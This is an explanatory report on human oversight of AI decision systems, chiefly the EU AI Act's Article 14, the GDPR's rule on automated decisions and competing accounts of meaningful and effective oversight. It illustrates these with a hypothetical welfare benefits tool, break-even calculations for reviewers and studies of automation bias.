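- **Remain aware of automation bias:** they keep this tendency in mind while they use the system.
- **Interpret the output:** they understand what a result means. "80% risk" might refer to fraud, to a clerical error or to the tool's own uncertainty.
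- **Disregard or reverse it:** they can decide not to use the system in a particular case, or can override its output.
- **Intervene or stop it:** they can bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

The last two items closely resemble the guidelines' examples of human command and ALTAI's question about a stop button. The second item, awareness of bias, is weaker than it sounds because a person can know about a bias and still have it.

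Schwemer and Koivisto argue that Article 14 assumes overseers with almost superhuman abilities, who can monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop a system they may not fully understand. In the Act's defence, paragraph 4 only requires the provider to make these things possible, without guaranteeing that the overseer will do them well. But this duty is limited, since it does not guarantee caseworkers any time to use what the provider supplies.

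Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 requires a human to be able to override the system, but not to be present. Inspectors can see that an organisation assigned and trained someone, but they cannot easily tell whether that person could step in.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

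The word "separately" is important. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. If both see a label that reads "95% match", or the second sees the first's decision, they may make the same mistakes, and both could confirm close to 10%.

The rule also has a large exception for uses in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the areas where a false match is most likely to lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

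### What deployers have to do

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, lists other oversight tasks for deployers. They must follow the instructions for use, make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative, and suspend the system if it creates risks or malfunctions.

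The Act lets deployers decide how to resource the provider's oversight measures, and sets no minimum time or number of staff. The amount of review required therefore depends largely on the provider's instructions. If these state that a caseworker needs ten minutes to review each recommendation to stop a benefit, an agency that allows one minute is not following them. If they only recommend "appropriate human review", the agency can decide what that means. A provider that wants to sell its tool as a way to save staff has little reason to give precise instructions.

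Splitting the duty makes sense because the provider controls the design and the deployer controls the workplace, but it also lets each blame the other. After a wrongful decision, the agency that used the system can say the screen hid the relevant figure, while the company that supplied it can say the caseworkers had too little training.

### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as software for robot-assisted surgery, is now 2 August 2028.

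Some systems will have even longer to comply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) says that a system already in use when the rules begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the welfare agency's tool is already in use when the rules begin and its design does not change significantly, the agency's claimants may have to wait until then for the protection of Article 14.

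The European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard translates legal requirements into technical ones. Once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. They missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second that August. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

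The standard on oversight is one of those. In its December 2025 guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), still expected a single standard to cover logging, transparency and oversight, and offered its own recommendations in the meantime. The standards bodies have since given oversight a separate part. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

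Judging by its table of contents, the draft covers practical conditions much more fully than ALTAI's five questions do. It sorts oversight measures into three groups: reviewing results afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. Sections cover how quickly a person has to react, what to do when nobody can intervene in real time, and overload. Another covers testing for automation bias, which goes further than making overseers aware of it. For biometric identification, the draft covers technical barriers against unreviewed matches and ways to keep reviewers independent of each other.

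Such a standard could largely determine what Article 14 means in practice, although the elected legislature will not have written it. The process is not very open either. DIN's catalogue lists the German edition of the draft at 105.20 euros or more, which is little for a software company but an obstacle for a claimants' group that wants to comment. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

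Official guidance is also incomplete. On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines explaining which systems are high-risk, and it accepted comments until 23 June. It does not appear to have finalised them. Separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements, which would include Article 14, are to follow. Neither set binds the courts.

### When a human's presence removes a duty

The laws described so far sometimes require an organisation to provide a human, and sometimes exempt it from a duty because a human is present.

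| Provision | Effect of human involvement | What the human has to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Fulfils a duty | Monitor the system, with the ability to override or stop it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Takes a decision outside the rule on automated decisions | Have real influence on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Can help to exempt a system from the high-risk rules | Make the assessment, or properly review what the system finds |
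| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Removes a duty to disclose that AI wrote a text | Review or edit the text, with someone responsible for publication |

One job may not cover both roles. Baum and Laux observe that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as calling for a human whose contribution is necessary to the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act calls for someone who can correct the system from outside. A supervisor who watches daily totals and can halt the benefits tool may help satisfy Article 14, but the individual decisions remain solely automated. If a caseworker decides every claim, Article 22 may not apply, even if the caseworker cannot detect a fault in the tool or stop it.

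Because the rule on automated decisions does not apply when a human decides, agencies have an incentive to use as little human time as possible. For an agency with 10,000 claims a month, approving each claim in ten seconds takes about 28 hours, while reviewing each for ten minutes takes about 1,670. If the law treated both as human decisions, the agency could avoid the rule with less than a fifth of one employee's time. Claimants would then be worse off than under an openly automated system, because they would lose the safeguards that Article 22 requires for automated decisions.

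Article 6(3) of the AI Act creates a similar temptation for providers. It exempts a system on the Annex III list if it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions and meets one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrates each of them:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing visa documents into fixed folders.
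- It improves the result of a completed human activity, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished decision.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without "proper human review". A tool that looks for inconsistencies in officials' past eligibility checks could qualify.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by giving an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits decision.

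The exemption removes the duty of oversight along with the other high-risk requirements. If a provider qualifies for it because a human reviews the results, the Act no longer requires that reviewer to have training, authority or a way to stop the system, even though the quality of the review then matters more.

The draft guidelines rule out most of the obvious ways to avoid high-risk classification. A provider cannot avoid it simply by requiring human involvement, because classification depends on the system's purpose, which adding a human does not change. The degree of involvement can count only as evidence that the system's own task is minor. The Commission also reads the four conditions narrowly. It treats labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" as a judgment, and recommending a result in a particular case as more than preparation for the decision.

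The welfare agency's tool therefore remains high-risk, no matter how many caseworkers read its recommendations. It probably also profiles claimants by evaluating their economic situation from their personal data, and the Act never exempts a system that profiles people. The provider could not avoid this classification by splitting the tool into several harmless-looking modules, because the Commission assesses a combined system as a whole, including AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

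For the third condition, European Commission guidance defines "proper" review as meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer must consider both the elements of the original assessment and the system's result, and the system must provide information about any discrepancy, not just flag it. This resembles the data protection authorities' test. But the provider itself decides whether the condition is met before it sells the system, so it relies on reviews by people it does not employ. Market surveillance authorities can challenge the provider's decision only if they examine it.

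Article 50(4) has a different safeguard. Since 2 August 2026, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest has had to disclose that AI generated it. The text is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. A news site that uses this exemption is responsible for the article, which gives it a reason to check the facts. An editor who skims 200 articles a day may still miss errors, and readers will not know that AI wrote the articles. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reported that the Commission issued guidelines on the transparency duties shortly before those duties took effect.

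Linking the exit to liability could work elsewhere too. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that a company can credibly promise a capable human behind its AI only if it agrees to pay when the promise fails. In his mathematical model, this depends on whether courts enforce payments larger than the client's actual loss. He knows of no court that has recognised keeping humans capable as an interest that would justify such payments. In the welfare case, the agency would be the client, so the payment would go to the agency rather than to the claimant who lost the benefit.

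## What makes oversight meaningful or effective

Laws and guidelines call for "meaningful" or "effective" human oversight, often as though the two words meant the same thing. Oversight is meaningful if the overseer is able to change the outcome, and effective if it reduces harm or improves decisions. An inspector can judge whether a caseworker's oversight is meaningful by looking at her authority, her information and the time she has, but judging whether it is effective requires knowing which decisions were right.

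The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, defines both "meaningful" and "effective" oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Meaningful oversight is active involvement by someone "empowered and positioned to monitor the system in a substantive way", rather than a formality or symbolic gesture. Effective oversight has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. The definitions overlap, because the EDPS also expects meaningful oversight to improve the quality of decisions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats the two words as synonyms.

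Oversight can be meaningful without being effective. A caseworker at a welfare agency may have the whole file, ten minutes for each claim and full authority to overrule the agency's benefits tool, which makes her oversight meaningful. But she may still do more harm than good if she restores some payments to people who are not entitled to them and stops other payments because an unfamiliar payslip looks suspicious.

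Suppose a clerk only compares the income on each claimant's payslip with the figure on the tool's screen. If they differ, the clerk presses a key to make the tool recalculate. The clerk never sees the recommendation and cannot overrule it. This check may catch hundreds of misread bonuses a year, so it is effective, but it gives the clerk no control over the decision.

Limiting a person's choices can improve the results. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a program proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, that answer is used automatically. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. On certain tasks, decisions were more accurate when people could choose only from the set. However, a person who sees that the right answer is missing cannot choose it.

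What overseers need may depend on the purpose of the oversight. *Don't blame me* (2026) studied how people felt about their part in a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. The study concludes that overseers need knowledge and a real choice to prevent ethically bad outcomes, but that both may matter less when the aim is only to improve performance.

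### Control that follows human reasons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Critics feared a "responsibility gap", in which a weapon kills someone and no human can properly answer for it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave the phrase a philosophical basis by adapting the idea of "guidance control" from the debate on free will. Roughly, people have guidance control over an action if it comes from their own way of deciding and that way responds to reasons, even if they could not have acted otherwise.

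For automated systems, this becomes two conditions, which *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study with physicians, quotes and explains:

- Tracking: the system demonstrably responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- Tracing: the system's actions trace back to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person who designs or uses it.

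The benefits tool fails the tracking condition when it stops a payment because of a yearly bonus, even though the claimant's need has not changed. If a caseworker notices the bonus and keeps the payment going, the tool and the caseworker together respond to the right reason. But a better tool might recognise bonuses by itself, and the person who understands its effects could be an engineer or the director. The two conditions therefore don't strictly require a caseworker.

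*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* deliberately departs from classic engineering theories of control, which concentrate on the causal link between a controller and a machine. In its account, meaningful human control depends mainly on whether the machine's behaviour changes with its controllers' reasons and goals. A caseworker with an override button has a causal link to the tool, but if she uses the button at random, the tool's behaviour isn't responding to any reason of hers.

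Someone still has to decide whose reasons count. The director wants to save money, Parliament wants to support people below a certain income, and the claimant wants to pay the rent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven limit the condition to relevant moral reasons, which should rule out a tool that follows a director's wish to cut costs regardless of the consequences. This limit does not settle what the agency should do when two legitimate reasons conflict, such as speed for everyone and care in difficult cases.

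The account is influential, but researchers have not agreed on it. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a literature review, counted 17 mentions of tracing and 12 of tracking, and found no consistent view on which conditions are essential. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* reports that the concept has remained relatively vague and contested in law.

### Four conditions for the overseer

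Sterz and colleagues start from the person who does the overseeing. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. Their answer has four parts:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. If the payment software ignores a caseworker's corrections, she has only what they call a pseudo-option.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and what would reduce it. The caseworker has to know that the tool misreads bonuses, but not how its code works.
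- Self-control: the person can decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce risks and gives due weight to other people's interests. A caseworker who favours claimants of her own ethnic group fails this condition, however well she knows the tool.

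All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. Someone who supervises a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone who checks a university's admissions tool may only need the power to disregard its recommendations.

"On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight" (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the result. It therefore sums up effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. By that standard, a caseworker who has only 30 seconds for each file is not morally responsible for missing an error, because she cannot know enough to find it.

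The EDPS has adopted the four conditions and gives examples of oversight that did not meet them. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had little causal power in practice because they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

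In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a system compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax records and issued debt notices where the figures differed. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without proper review because performance targets rewarded volume. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) treats this as a case where staff lacked "fitting intentions", although it traces their intentions to management.

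That label is a little unfair to the staff. An employee may have good intentions and want to check a notice carefully, but she will miss her target if she does. Ethics training might help with bad intentions, but it would not fix a bad target.

A measure can also support one condition for effective oversight and undermine another. Sterz and colleagues expect overseers who must explain their actions to pay closer attention. But if an agency requires a written report only when a caseworker overrules its tool, she may accept a recommendation she doubts. Dual roles create a similar problem. A personnel manager who must prevent unfair hiring and also invite only the best candidates will sometimes find that these duties conflict.

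### Judging oversight by its results

A person can meet all four conditions without making anyone safer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore assesses effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Its framework came out of a 2025 seminar in Germany and is the work of twenty researchers from fields including computer science, psychology, philosophy and law.

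One account describes three increasingly demanding ways for human oversight to be effective. In a handover, a human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the human identifies inadequate results and decides whether to override them. Synergy also requires the human to leave good results alone often enough that human and system together do better than either could alone. A caseworker who finds most of the system's mistakes has achieved error detection, but she falls short of synergy if she also overrides many correct decisions.

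The framework divides oversight into monitoring and intervention, each with its own preconditions. If the benefits tool misreads a bonus, for example, the caseworker can help the claimant only if five things go right:

1. The bonus appears somewhere on her screen.
2. She notices it among the other entries.
3. She understands that it makes the tool's income figure wrong.
4. She has the authority, skill and willingness to restore the payment.
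5. She can do so before payday, without an unreasonable amount of work.

Even then, the caseworker has corrected only one claim. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of correction real-time oversight, and argue that it often needs two further layers. In systemic oversight, people review many decisions together and make changes such as retraining the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In this example, the caseworker would report the bonus to a developer, who would look for the same fault in other claims, and a compliance officer could require a fix.

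Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the work to the other. The trials tested whether the template was usable and helped people think through oversight arrangements, but not whether it reduced harm, which is the framework's own standard.

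The three accounts differ on whether to assess the overseer, the results, or the system's relation to people. Three hypothetical cases at the welfare agency show where they disagree.

| Situation | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful, well-equipped caseworker adds as many errors as she removes | Probably meaningful control, if she responds to the right reasons | Effective only if her knowledge counts as sufficient | Not effective, unless her errors do less harm than the tool's |
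| A lazy caseworker restores every stopped payment unread, in a month when most stops are wrong | No control, because she responds to no reasons | Not effective, because she lacks knowledge and fitting intentions | Harm falls, but she is hardly monitoring anything |
| No caseworker, but the tool recognises hardship and the director understands its effects | Can be meaningful control | Effective only if the director supervises the tool and meets the four conditions | Effective only if somebody monitors, can intervene and reduces harm |

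The careful caseworker is the hardest case for Sterz and colleagues. They could reply that someone who so often mistakes right decisions for wrong ones does not know enough. But the agency would discover this only by counting her mistakes, and it would then be judging her oversight by its results instead of by the four conditions. The conditions are more useful before results are available. For example, an agency that finds its caseworkers cannot see the income figure can identify the problem without waiting a year for error statistics.

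### The British tests of 2026

In September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed human oversight in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which followed an inquiry with more than 70 written submissions and ten public evidence sessions. The committee concluded that putting a person in the loop does not by itself make that person's involvement meaningful. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) explains that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's result.

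British law uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement" without defining it, so the committee's reasoning fills a gap, though it does not bind courts or ministers. An agency can also design for independence. Sterz and colleagues mention the option of showing reviewers the system's result only after they have reached their own decision. A caseworker who has first worked out the claimant's income can compare her figure with the tool's, but each claim takes her longer.

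The committee also complains that powerful developers can pass liability on to deployers who are less able to prevent harm. This affects oversight because the company that designs the reviewer's screen largely decides what the reviewer can know.

Crick is chief scientific adviser at the ministry that includes the British government's digital service, but writes in a personal capacity. He argues that a reviewer must have genuine permission, and the practical power, to act on an independent judgment in the time available. He proposes three tests: controllability, authority and contestability. If any of them fails, having a human in the loop can hide that people have in effect handed the decision to the system.

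At the welfare agency, controllability depends on whether anyone is technically able to correct or halt the tool in time, and authority depends on whether the agency's rules and managers let them do so. Contestability concerns the claimant, who may not know that a tool influenced the decision. Even if she does, she may not learn what happened in her case from a general explanation of how the tool works. She also needs a way to take her objection to someone who can change the decision.

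Unlike the four conditions, Crick's tests include contestability. A caseworker could have causal power, knowledge, self-control and good intentions even if no claimant knew they could object. Sterz and colleagues would consider her an effective overseer, but the agency would fail Crick's contestability test.

Oversight groups, like individual reviewers, can lack authority. In 2020, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had set up an external advisory group with no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Even knowledgeable and independent members might therefore have had no effect on the grades.

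*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people as well as on the overseer's relationship with the machine. For example, a caseworker who can phone an engineer about odd bonus figures is in a better position than one whose reports go unanswered in a shared mailbox, even if both have the same screen and formal powers.

### When a reviewer adds more errors than she removes

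Whether review reduces the number of errors depends partly on how often reviewers correct the tool's errors and how often they overturn its correct results. In a hypothetical example, the benefits tool handles 10,000 claims and a reviewer checks all of them. She corrects 60% of the tool's errors and wrongly overturns 3% of its correct results.

| | Tool wrong on 5% of claims | Tool wrong on 2% of claims |
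|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 200 |
| Errors she corrects | 300 | 120 |
| New errors she makes | 285 | 294 |
| Errors after review | 485 | 374 |

With the weaker tool, the reviewer removes 15 more errors than she adds. At ten minutes a claim, this takes about 1,670 hours, or 111 hours for each error in the net reduction. With the better tool, approving every claim unread would leave 200 errors, and her review nearly doubles that number.

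The reason is that a good tool gives a reviewer few errors to find and many correct results to spoil. Let e be the share of the tool's results that are wrong, h the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct results that she wrongly overturns. Out of N claims, she removes h·e·N errors and adds f·(1 − e)·N. Dividing both by N gives the condition under which review reduces the total:

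h·e > f·(1 − e)

Solving this for e gives e > f/(h + f). For this reviewer the threshold is 0.03/0.63, or about 4.8%. If the tool is wrong less often than that, she makes the results worse.

To meet the condition, the ratio h/f, which is how many times as likely the reviewer is to overturn a wrong result as a right one, must be greater than (1 − e)/e, where e is the tool's error rate. If the tool is wrong on 5% of claims, the ratio must be greater than 19, and hers is 20. If the tool were wrong on 2%, the ratio would have to be greater than 49.

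Making reviewers more suspicious does not necessarily make oversight more effective. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as signal detection, the task of distinguishing a signal from noise. In such tasks, a reviewer who raises the alarm on less evidence finds more of the real errors but also raises more false alarms. To find more errors without raising more false alarms, the reviewer needs better information or more skill.

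#### Errors that do unequal harm

The condition treats all errors as equally harmful. If each of the tool's errors causes harm a and each of the reviewer's errors causes harm b, review reduces total harm when h·e·a > f·(1 − e)·b.

Suppose that wrongly paying a benefit does one unit of harm, wrongly stopping one does five, and the tool is wrong on 2% of claims. If all 10,000 recommendations were to stop a benefit, the tool's 200 errors would do 1,000 units of harm. Review would leave 80 wrongful stops and add 294 wrongful payments, reducing the harm to 694 units, so it would be worthwhile even though the number of errors rose. If all the recommendations were to pay, review would increase the harm from 200 units to 1,550, because the 294 added errors would be wrongful stops.

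An agency could let one caseworker restore a payment but require a second opinion before anyone overturns a recommendation to pay. This would give each caseworker less power but would probably make oversight more effective.

An agency has to decide what counts as a correct decision before it can measure whether oversight reduces errors. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) identifies three purposes of oversight that bear on fairness: correcting errors and bias, keeping people accountable, and bringing empathy into decisions. It gives the example of a teacher who extends a deadline after learning that a failing student looks after siblings at home. If a caseworker did the same for a claimant who missed a deadline while in hospital, a count based on the strict rule would record that the caseworker had wrongly overturned a correct decision.

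#### Reviewing only the doubtful claims

Review works better when it concentrates on claims the tool is likely to get wrong, because e in the condition is then the error rate among the reviewed claims. Suppose the tool is wrong on 2% of 10,000 claims but marks 1,000 as doubtful, and these contain 120 of its 200 errors. The same reviewer corrects 72 of them and wrongly overturns about 26 of the other 880 claims. Total errors fall from 200 to about 154, in a tenth of the time needed to review every claim. If the agency picked 1,000 claims at random instead, she would correct about 12 errors and add about 29.

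The EDPS wants automated welfare systems to alert a human to unclear cases, for example where income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. But it warns that such systems often cannot detect when a case is beyond their competence. A tool that reads a bonus as monthly pay may not flag the claim. In the example, 80 errors remain among the 9,000 claims that nobody reviews, so the agency would still need to check a sample of those.

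Doubtful claims may also be harder for people to judge. If the reviewer corrected only 40% of the errors in these claims and wrongly overturned 8% of the correct results, she would remove 48 errors and add 70.

An agency therefore has to measure h and f rather than assume them. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the difficulty as a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments, which take a lot of resources.

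Even an experiment needs many claims with known answers. If the agency rechecked 500 ordinary claims and the tool was wrong on 2% of them, the agency would find about ten errors. A reviewer who corrects 60% of errors on average could easily catch only four of those ten, or as many as eight. The agency could instead plant 200 made-up errors among her claims, but she may start to look harder if she sees errors more often than usual.

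## How well human overseers perform

Human oversight rests largely on the assumption that a trained person will notice and correct an AI system's errors. At a welfare agency, for example, a caseworker should recognise a mistaken recommendation to stop a benefit and keep the payment going. Researchers have studied this assumption since the early decades of aircraft automation, with mostly discouraging results. Few of the experiments used AI as capable as the models of 2026, so they are better evidence about human overseers than about the errors current systems make.

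### Twelve assumptions that can fail

The EDPS lists twelve common assumptions about oversight that it considers flawed. Two are about the technology, seven are about how people and systems interact, and three are about the overseer.

Designers assume that a system will operate only in the conditions they planned for, and that it will hand control to a human in any others. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, so it could not warn the driver about the truck, and he died in the crash.

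One assumption about how people interact with automated systems is that automation does not affect human judgment. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a program that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but observers reported that officers often followed the rating. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) argues that an organisation whose staff rely this heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as fully automated.

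Contrary to another of these beliefs, explanations do not always help overseers. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper, sometimes with a machine learning system's recommendation. Their choices became less accurate when the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation. A caseworker might similarly accept a wrong recommendation displayed with the reason "income above limit", because the short reason makes the recommendation look already checked.

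The last three assumptions are that overseers know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner, but have reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. American investigators criticised both the driver's inattention and Uber's failure to guard against it.

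The EDPS chose these cases because oversight failed in them, so they show how it fails but not how often. People rarely write case studies about overseers who prevented accidents. Experiments can give a better estimate of the failure rate, because researchers know which recommendations were wrong.

### Experiments on hiring and lending

Much of the recent work concerns discrimination. In a University of Washington laboratory experiment, people who chose job candidates with AI advice tended to reproduce the AI's bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The senior author, Aylin Caliskan, said the team used a laboratory because real hiring data are almost impossible to obtain.

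The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment in Italy and Germany in 2023. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe three stages:

1. **Applicants.** The researchers recruited 528 members of the public, who added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. Each applicant also borrowed 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to return to the lender.
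2. **AI systems.** The team trained models to predict who would do well at each task. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. It was right about 91% of the time, against 84.5% for the fair version.
3. **Deciders.** The team then asked 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking to choose between two applicants, twelve times in a row. Of these, 460 worked alone, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told them whether relying on their system could lead them to discriminate. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen had performed.

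Despite the warning, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when a system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice.

The advice nevertheless changed who got chosen. Professionals who worked alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic system. The fair system did not reduce the bias by nationality.

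These overseers therefore made opposite mistakes, ignoring much of the good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion, and absorbing some of the bias in the bad advice. Even a weak influence can matter across many decisions. If a system shifts choices between men and women from an even split to 55% men, men get 550 of every 1,000 jobs instead of 500, but nobody could detect that shift in one manager's twelve decisions.

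The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups, so AI advice neither reduced nor increased their personal biases. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and asked for guidance on when to override a system. The Commission's own summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

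The experiment has limits. The participants were real professionals, but adding numbers for five minutes differs from a real job, and they earned only a few euros. The models were also far simpler than current ones, which can write a persuasive argument for the candidate they recommend. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites recent research in which fluent AI assistance left people with a strong sense of understanding but the least learning, which suggests that newer systems could be harder to question.

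The professionals earned more if their applicants performed well, and the generic system predicted performance better, so they had a financial reason to accept its discriminatory advice. Employers can create the same conflict, so the result is more relevant to real workplaces. But it does not show how people would behave if their only task were to prevent discrimination.

### People and AI together

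In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results. On average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Working together reduced performance in decision tasks but improved it in tasks where people created something. When the AI was better than the people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, but when the AI was not better, the combination outperformed both.

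This pattern fits the break-even calculation for reviewers, which shows that a reviewer can more easily do net harm when a system makes fewer errors. But a person and an AI that together do worse than the AI alone may still do better than the person alone. An agency without an AI tool could therefore gain from adopting one, even if its caseworkers made the tool's results slightly worse.

A better model can improve outcomes even when human overseers make its decisions less accurate, so Wilson and colleagues' suggestion that better models may lead to poorer outcomes does not follow directly. Suppose the first version of the benefits tool is right on 80% of claims, and caseworkers who use it are right on 84%. A later version is right on 95%, and caseworkers who use it are right on 92%. Claimants are better off with the later version, although caseworkers now lower its accuracy by three percentage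 points instead of raising it by four. If this pattern holds for current models, the agency has a growing reason to take caseworkers out of routine decisions, but no reason to go back to the weaker tool.

Average accuracy can also obscure how serious individual errors are. A reviewer might lower it by a percentage point but prevent the one error that would have made a family homeless.

Older research attributes some oversight failures to automation bias, which leads people to follow wrong advice or miss problems that the system did not flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 experiment on flight tasks in which people checked other information less when they had an automated aid. In 2020, researchers found that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. The EDPS reports a similar result from 2023 for 27 radiologists, who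 each assessed 50 mammograms. Wrong suggestions made them less accurate at every level of experience.

Overseers' behaviour can also change over time. A 2018 study of judges in Kentucky found that they adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations at first and then drifted back towards their old habits. A test in the first month after launch may therefore poorly predict how people will use a system a year later.

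### Why records of overrides are hard to read

Evidence from real workplaces avoids the artificial conditions of a laboratory but is harder to interpret. Advisers at the Polish job centres had the authority to override a profiling program but little practical power to do so. Some managers discouraged overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities, and the program presented its results in ways that made it difficult to tell whether they suited the person. The EDPS gives no figure for how often advisers changed the category the program assigned.

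VioGén is a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. In 2022 the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. This figure alone doesn't prove that officers approved whatever the system recommended.

Suppose the benefits tool makes 10,000 recommendations, 500 of them wrong, and two teams at the welfare agency each reject 500. The first team rejects exactly the wrong ones and leaves no errors. The second rejects 500 at random, so it catches about 25 errors and overturns about 475 correct results. It leaves about 950 errors, almost twice as many as the tool made. Both teams have a 95% agreement rate, and only someone who knows the right answers can tell which team did better.

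Some decisions have no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of an overseer whom Article 14 requires to protect job candidates from discrimination. A provider may define fairness by a statistical measure, but EU non-discrimination law has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics. If the overseer accepts a shortlist that one expert considers fair and another does not, it is hard to establish whether automation bias influenced the decision. Such disputes may also arise over discretionary welfare payments, though not over whether a bonus counts as monthly income.

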